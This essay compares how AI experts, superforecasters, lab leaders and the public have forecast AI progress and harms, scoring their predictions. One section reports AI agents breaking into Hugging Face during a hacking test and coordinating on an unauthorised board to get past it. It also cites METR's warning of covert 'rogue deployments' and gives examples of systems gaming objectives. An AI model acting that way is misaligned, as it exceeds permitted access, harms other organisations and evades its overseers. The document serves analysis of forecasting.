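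Even a large collection of personal accounts from AI developers would overrepresent those who became more worried about the technology. Someone who becomes more alarmed has a reason to resign and explain why in public, while someone whose fears fade after a few years in a lab usually stays in the job.

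## Whether insiders or outsiders have forecast AI better

Dated forecasts can be checked once the date has passed, whereas the accounts of people who leave AI labs explain what they believe without showing whether they are right. So far, AI experts have predicted AI progress somewhat better than skilled forecasters from outside the field, although both groups underestimated how fast AI would advance. Neither group has shown that it is better at predicting harm.

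### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and were offered money for accuracy and for persuading one another. Many questions concerned the distant future, but some had answers within three years.

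By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the participants.

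The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Brier score, a common measure of error in probability forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

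The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, but a worse score of 0.25 if they say either 10% or 50%.

The tournament also had questions about three benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The scores below treat each result as an event that either happened or didn't:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
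|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Result on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The same advances in language models probably produced all four results, so they are not independent tests. Anyone who underestimated those advances was likely to be wrong on all four. The table is good evidence that the AI boom surprised superforecasters more than experts, but weaker evidence that experts will better predict future developments.

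Experts may also have done better on AI simply because they expected more progress, whether or not they understood it better. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology too, but there their optimism made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Experts in both fields seem to have expected a lot of their own technology, but only AI exceeded their expectations.

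Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Assuming no change would have forecast the AI benchmarks very poorly, though, so the tie between experts and superforecasters across all 38 questions is weak evidence about whom to trust on AI.

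### Forecasts of extinction

The two groups were much further apart on the rest of the century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. These forecasts covered all causes, and the groups disagreed most about AI.

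After the 38 questions resolved, the institute checked whether participants who had forecast the near future more accurately gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Waiting won't settle the matter soon either. Humanity's survival to 2026 hardly favours either forecast, because both implied nearly the same chance of it. If each risk were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of surviving the first four years would have been 99.7% under the experts' 6% and 99.95% under the superforecasters' 1%.

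Participants who were best at predicting one another's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This could be a sign of good judgement, but it could also mean that people with conventional opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

The experts in the tournament were an unusual group. According to comments under the institute's announcement, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. Less committed or less worried experts might have given a lower estimate of extinction risk.

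### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025 the institute has asked a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), new questions every month. The panel includes superforecasters and members of the public as well as 339 experts. Murphy and colleagues tell participants in advance how they will determine the correct answer to each question.

In the panel's first three surveys, experts expected more progress than the public on most questions. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

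The forecasts of panel members from the AI industry did not differ systematically from those of economists, policy researchers or academic computer scientists. This suggests that working for an AI company doesn't by itself make people expect faster progress. The evidence is weaker for frontier labs, because so few of the panel's industry members work at one.

Lab leaders expected much faster progress than the panel did. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' public statements as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The first report contrasted this with the panel's figure of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030. The institute at first presented that figure as a probability, but it is a predicted share of a vote.

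*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how far a forecaster's own probability can differ from their prediction of the panel's vote. Someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Their best guess for the panel's vote would then be 23% of 90 plus 77% of 20, or about 36%. The institute defended asking about the panel because it can score a forecast of a vote but can't objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", and said its main findings rested on other evidence. That seems fair, but at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

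A later question gives better evidence of the gap between the panel's forecasts and those of lab leaders. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercial system that could outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Lab leaders often use a looser definition, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

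So far, AI has improved faster than the panel expected. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader commented, there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together already solved three. Still, the panel had expected AI to take five years to reach that score.

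Something similar happened with software tasks. In the spring 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had occurred in under three weeks.

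Superforecasters have raised their ratings of AI's likely impact more than experts have. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them in nine months. Outsiders who started with a worse forecast seem to have been correcting it quickly.

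### The Millennium Prize forecast

One of the panel's forecasts looks like a clear failure but may not be one. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

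AI helped solve two of the problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an internal AI system that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Computers have checked both proofs step by step.

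A 10% chance by the end of 2027 now looks far too low as a forecast of what AI could do, but the panel's question had stricter conditions. It resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports by the deadline that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and probably impossible without AI.

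Read literally, the question could still resolve as "yes" by the end of 2027, because it asks for a report of a solution, not the award of a prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement that someone had found and formally verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance", but defended its own "unhurried" evaluation. Its September statement, *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), said only that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled".

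Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, read the question more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute's prize conditions had been met, including publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. On his reading, neither proof can count before late 2028.

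The possible scores are very different:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by end of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by end of 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, by end of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by end of 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The 2030 forecasts will probably be a fairer test, because by then the question is likely to resolve as "yes" on either reading. If it does, the experts would score 0.64, worse than if they had forecast 50%.

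Forecasters' written reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Many who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, and they may turn out to be right about 2027. Others argued that language models could not do this kind of mathematics, which was wrong however the question resolves. One expert, for example, thought that the AI of the time could apply known techniques but couldn't do creative mathematics of this kind.

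People with much better information were surprised too. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September 2026, a week before it published the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did comparatively well. In about November 2025 they gave a 38% chance that the next problem to be solved would be solved by AI (*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question posted by isinlor in 2020), though the question did not require a solution as early as 2027.

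### Predictions by lab leaders

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more accurate forecast than the panel. In January 2025 he said that the company, working with mathematicians, was "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem and would solve it within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI produced the proof about two months after his deadline.

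Some of the best-known predictions by lab leaders, with their status in early December 2026, are:

| Who and when | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Correct |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
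| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind and its partners would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by about July 2026 | Two months too early, and wrong about who would do it |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Undecided |
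| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Someone would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's second term as president | Undecided |

Musk's prediction failed by a wide margin. Even in April 2026, the best model that METR had measured could reliably complete only software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Amodei's claim about code was closer, since AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, but in September 2025 AI wrote far less than 90% of code across the industry.

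In this small sample, lab leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early, while the panel and the tournament's participants predicted dates that were too late. The leaders' errors were generally larger for broad claims. Hassabis was talking about a specific project that he could see and others couldn't, which is where an insider should have the greatest advantage, whereas nobody has privileged information about when AI will surpass people at everything.

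These predictions can't be scored as strictly as the panel's. Most came without probabilities, and AGI has no agreed definition, so Altman and his critics may still disagree about whether his prediction came true when Trump's term ends. People also tend to remember the most striking statements, which are more likely to be wrong than the cautious ones. Lab leaders also raise money from investors who want to hear about fast progress.

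Scoring forecasts against a single deadline can also give the better forecaster a worse score. If Hassabis's statement meant an 80% chance by July 2026, his Brier score would be 0.64. Someone who thought the problem was a century away and gave it 1% would score 0.0001, although Hassabis had a far more accurate view of what was coming. Asking for probabilities at several dates, as the panel does, reduces this effect.

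Mayland, an outsider, called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast, and spent much of his effort deciding how seriously to take this insider's claim. His forecast of 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median, and he suspected that others had given the statement too little weight or hadn't seen it.

### Timelines from surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish in AI when machines will master particular tasks, so their forecasts can also be checked. In the 2016 survey, their combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of translating languages as well as people by 2024 and a 50% chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026. The translation forecast was about right, but ChatGPT and its successors could write such essays about three years earlier than forecast.

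They were too optimistic about robots. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and that has taken longer. Judging forecasters only by the tasks that AI has already achieved would make almost any group look too cautious, because tasks that are running late tend to be left out. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, half of all tasks should arrive before their median date.

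The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives more direct evidence that researchers had underestimated the pace of progress. Their combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. ChatGPT came out during that year, and the 13-year shift shows that the advance evidently surprised many people in the field. The researchers also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. AI agents could do both by late 2026, slightly earlier than forecast.

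### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly found that specialists were about as accurate as informed outsiders at forecasting politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same economic growth. On average, the experts did slightly worse than if they had given each outcome an equal chance. Specialists in a region were hardly better at forecasting its future than experts on other subjects, and simple statistical rules were more accurate than all of them.

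Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds easily. He later helped identify the superforecasters, mostly by picking the most accurate 2% of participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. He is now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist.

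AI may be harder to forecast for people with that cautious style. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for elections and wars but worked badly for AI benchmarks. There, people with one big idea, that bigger models trained with more computing power would keep improving, were right for several years in a row. That doesn't overturn Tetlock's finding, because someone who relies on one idea will do very well when it is right but may be the last to notice when it stops working.

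Tetlock's work is also a reason to distrust everyone's forecasts for 2100. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he reported that the accuracy of the political experts' forecasts fell towards chance at about five years ahead. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for a new generation of forecasting tournaments, acknowledges that debates about the long term tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

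### Why forecasting progress differs from forecasting harm

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict harm, which also depends on whether someone misuses the system or loses control of it, whether defences fail, and whether the response comes too late. Suppose two forecasters both see an 80% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to find serious flaws in the software that runs a power grid. If it can, one sees a 30% chance that attackers will use it and, if they do, a 50% chance that they will get past the defences, which makes a successful attack 12% likely. The other puts these chances at 5% and 10%, which makes a successful attack 0.4% likely, a 30-fold difference even though they agree about AI's progress.

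In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. They found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

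A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 suggests that skill at one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee skill at another. Most respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their predictions were close on most benchmarks. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. They were further off on a cybersecurity test, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%.

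The survey's respondents did less well on questions about risk. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise during the year. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, and the average Brier score was 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and a company's danger rating measures what a model could help someone do, not harm that has happened.

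The respondents also misjudged AI's effects on the world. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, predicting $16 billion when the real figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

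Forecasters of progress can also learn from their mistakes in a way that forecasters of catastrophe can't. New benchmark results come out every few weeks, so someone who keeps underestimating progress will soon find out, while someone who overestimates or underestimates the risk of catastrophe tenfold may never find out. Smaller disasters would provide some feedback. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

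A better forecast of AI progress should still affect a forecast of harm. The same survey, held in May and June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Ignoring the cases in between, someone who accepted those figures and thought rapid progress 20% likely would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If recent results raised their estimate of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate of the overall risk would rise to 6.8%.

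So people who underestimated AI progress have a reason to raise their estimates of risk, unless they had already allowed for faster progress. But the calculation depends just as much on the 2% and the 10%, and no one's record of forecasting benchmarks shows that those numbers are right.

Forecasts of harm also depend on how people respond to warnings. Some of the panel's experts doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend two models came on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed. The order didn't count as such a restriction,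 because Anthropic had already released the models.

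## Who foresaw particular harms from AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe, but several smaller harms from AI have already happened, and readers can look up who predicted them. Insiders and outsiders each foresaw some. Several of the best warnings came from people with both inside and outside knowledge, such as outside testers with access to unreleased models. Both groups also warned of harms that did not happen, and a list of real harms leaves those warnings out.

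### A test for foresight

A reasonable test of whether someone foresaw a harm, rather than only claiming to afterward, is whether they made a dated public statement before the first well-documented case, in terms specific enough to be wrong. "Criminals will use AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money" is specific enough, because criminals might have found the method useless, but "someone will misuse AI" is too vague to refute. This test is weaker than the one used to score forecasts of AI progress, because hardly anyone who warned of a harm gave it a probability or a deadline.

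### Seven harms and their early warnings

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, later tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their paper *Gender Shades* (2018) used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women.

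This work measured an existing problem. In 2009 many people watched a video in which a Hewlett-Packard webcam followed a white woman's face but not her Black colleague's. In 2012 Brendan Klare and colleagues reported that face-recognition algorithms were less accurate for Black people, women and young adults. But Buolamwini and Gebru also warned that a false match in security footage could lead to a false accusation of a crime. In 2019 Nijeer Parks, a Black man, spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after a false match, one of the first publicly known cases of this kind. That warning passes the test, although researchers at Georgetown University had raised similar concerns in 2016.

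Early warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI, mostly did not identify who would be harmed first. In July 2017 the policy analysts Greg Allen and Taniel Chan warned that AI would make convincing audio and video forgeries cheap, and worried that this would erode trust in evidence. That December the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. No well-known forecast had predicted this use, although people had been pasting celebrities' faces onto pornographic photographs for years. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

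Nabla, a French health technology company, foresaw that chatbots might encourage self-harm. In October 2020 it published the results of testing OpenAI's GPT-3 as a medical assistant. When a pretend patient asked whether he should kill himself, the model replied that he should. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, which his widow blamed for his death.

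Delusions are a closer case. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, because talking to one feels so like talking to a person. Reports of many such cases followed in 2025. But in July 2023 a London court had heard that a chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, who was psychotic, in his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Østergaard therefore misses the strict test by a few weeks, though he described the pattern about two years before most people had heard of it.

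*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper, for example by automating the personalised emails that trick people into giving away passwords. Its 26 authors came from universities, civil society and OpenAI, and they considered only technology that seemed plausible within five years. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers working for several governments were using language models for tasks of this kind. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 paper.

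The oldest successful warning is about systems that game their objective, doing what their instructions literally reward instead of what people wanted. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that a machine programmed to win a war game might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including the country's survival. In the early 1980s Eurisko, a program that rated its own rules by how useful they were, produced a rule that earned a high rating by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. In a better-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game, and the boat circled through the same targets for points and never finished the race.

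### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Early accounts described one or two agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR later counted about 700 that took part over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past the test.

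According to Fortune (2026), AI safety researchers and policy analysts had warned of such incidents for years. The most specific warning came from METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable unreleased models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR had also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, The Decoder reported.

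METR only partly passes the test. It identified the right kind of system at the right companies a few months in advance, but a claim that something is "plausible" is hard to refute, and agents running in secret are not the same as an intrusion into another company. Experts also dispute how well the event fits the older fear of AI escaping human control. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. The magazine describes an agent that pursued its objective much further than researchers intended. On that reading, Wiener's warning about machines that follow instructions too literally fits the intrusion better than warnings about machines that rebel.

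| Harm | First well-documented case | Best earlier warning | Who gave it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis less accurate for darker skin | 2009–2012 | None well known | – | No |
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | 2019 | Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018 | Computer scientists, one of them at a company they tested | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | Allen and Chan, July 2017, on forgery in general | Policy analysts | No |
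| Chatbots encouraging self-harm | March 2023 | Nabla, October 2020 | A company testing another company's model | Yes |
| Chatbots feeding delusions | July 2023 | Østergaard, August 2023 | A psychiatrist | No, by weeks |
| AI-aided hacking | February 2024 | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018 | Academics, civil society and OpenAI staff | Yes |
| Systems that game their objective | Early 1980s | Wiener, 1960 | A mathematician | Yes |
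| AI agents breaking into Hugging Face | July 2026 | METR, by June 2026 | An outside evaluator with inside access | Partly |

A "no" means only that no well-known statement passes; somebody may have made an obscure one. The table has too few cases to rank insiders against outsiders, but it does suggest that technical knowledge alone was a poor guide to who would get hurt. The analysts who foresaw deepfakes understood the technology, but they were thinking about courts and governments, not about women whose photographs were online.

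### What researchers foresee in their own work

Famous warnings come from people who chose to give them. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society, and these statements provide a better sample of ordinary researchers' views. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 of them.

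Most statements were brief, with an average length of 169 words. For about 10% of papers, authors in effect declined to write one, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. They declined for a quarter of theory papers, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field behind face recognition and deepfakes, averaged 166 words, while those in papers on language averaged 223 even without the GPT-3 paper. The average statement used 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Length and word counts are crude measures of thought, but they suggest that most authors treated the statement as a formality.

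Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, employment in 6% and effects on the media, mainly false information, in 6%. Efficiency was the most common subject (30%), and authors usually presented it as a benefit. Only about 10% included anything about when an effect might occur, usually only whether it would be immediate.

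Some of these statements would pass the test for foresight. Researchers who built a system for planning health workers' visits, for example, wrote that it might encourage clinics to replace those workers with automated calls and texts. Other statements could never be wrong, such as a remark that people might apply any reinforcement learning method, including the researchers' own, to military activities. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors seemed to have written their statements at the end of their projects, when it was too late to change much. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they discussed possible harms.

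Interviews give some idea of why researchers wrote so little. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of them in AI or closely related fields. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already experienced some. Yet none regularly looked for them in advance. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none. They thought about consequences mainly when a grant application, an ethics review or a conference required it.

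Several of their reasons would apply to well-meaning AI developers too. Some assumed that research intended to help people was unlikely to hurt them. Others thought their prototypes were too obscure for anyone to misuse, but couldn't say at what stage they would need to start worrying. Some relied on their university's ethics board, although under US rules, such boards are meant to protect a study's participants and not to consider its long-term effects on society. Junior researchers expected their supervisors to spot problems, and some supervisors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

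Outsiders often noticed what the researchers had missed. One doctoral student changed research topics after reading comments on Reddit about a video of the project. Another released a demonstration expecting little interest and received more than a million inputs from people trying to make it fail. Do and colleagues also heard of people preventing harms early. One supervisor turned down a student's idea because of how people might misuse it. Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, and academics may behave differently from company staff, who usually know more about how people will use a product.

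### Comparing different groups' lists of harms

Developers who publish models on Hugging Face can describe them in a document called a model card, which often has a section on risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks in these cards with risks named in research papers and with incidents that journalists had reported. Some of the shares were:

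| Type of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' papers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures and limitations (37%). These two categories made up 27% and 24% of incidents, so developers were right that they mattered. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook deliberate misuse and misinformation.

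That conclusion is stronger for developers than for researchers, who mentioned malicious use nearly as often as it occurred. Even for developers, the comparison is only a rough test of foresight. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 52,983 still had the blank template. The developers' percentages also include many copies of the same text, so a few popular cards have a large influence. Most of the incidents happened before or during the years when developers wrote the cards. Somebody who publishes a model for sorting film reviews also has little reason to mention fraud. News reports overrepresent sudden harms with an identifiable victim. A slow loss of skill among people who rely on AI would seldom make the news, so researchers may be right to pay it more attention than reporters do.

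People can name more kinds of harm when someone helps them imagine a situation. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy made up 79% of the answers from participants who received no story. Participants who read stories named a wider range of harms, and those who also discussed the stories named the widest. The researchers measured this range with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. It rose from 2.3 without a story to 2.9 with one and 3.7 with discussion. These values are roughly equivalent to answers spread evenly over 5, 8 and 13 of the 17 possible kinds of harm.

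AI practitioners responded similarly in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). They typically listed no more than five harms per task, but those who read vivid stories of past failures spent longer and listed more varied harms. So practitioners may overlook harms partly because nobody has asked them to think about them for long. Neither experiment shows that the longer lists were more accurate, because a harm that is easy to imagine may never happen.

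In *ECHO* (2025), participants, mostly students, matched types of harm to short scenarios about people in other roles. Some chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence. The researchers warn that such answers cannot replace the direct experience of people in those roles. None of these studies gave the public, affected groups, experts and AI models the same task and then waited to see whose predicted harms occurred, which would be the best way to learn who foresees harms.

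### Why outsiders can know more

The best-known study of outsiders who knew something that experts didn't is about sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the accident onto the Cumbrian hills. The government's scientists expected the contamination to fall within weeks, so in June ministers announced a three-week ban on moving and slaughtering sheep. But the scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants absorb little of it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants kept taking up caesium and sheep kept eating the plants, and the last restrictions did not end until 2012.

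The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had also ignored what farmers knew about their own work. Officials advised farmers to keep their flocks in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but the farmers knew the valleys had too little grass and that they would need it later in the year. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral would absorb the caesium, farmers said animals used to the open hillside would lose condition in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

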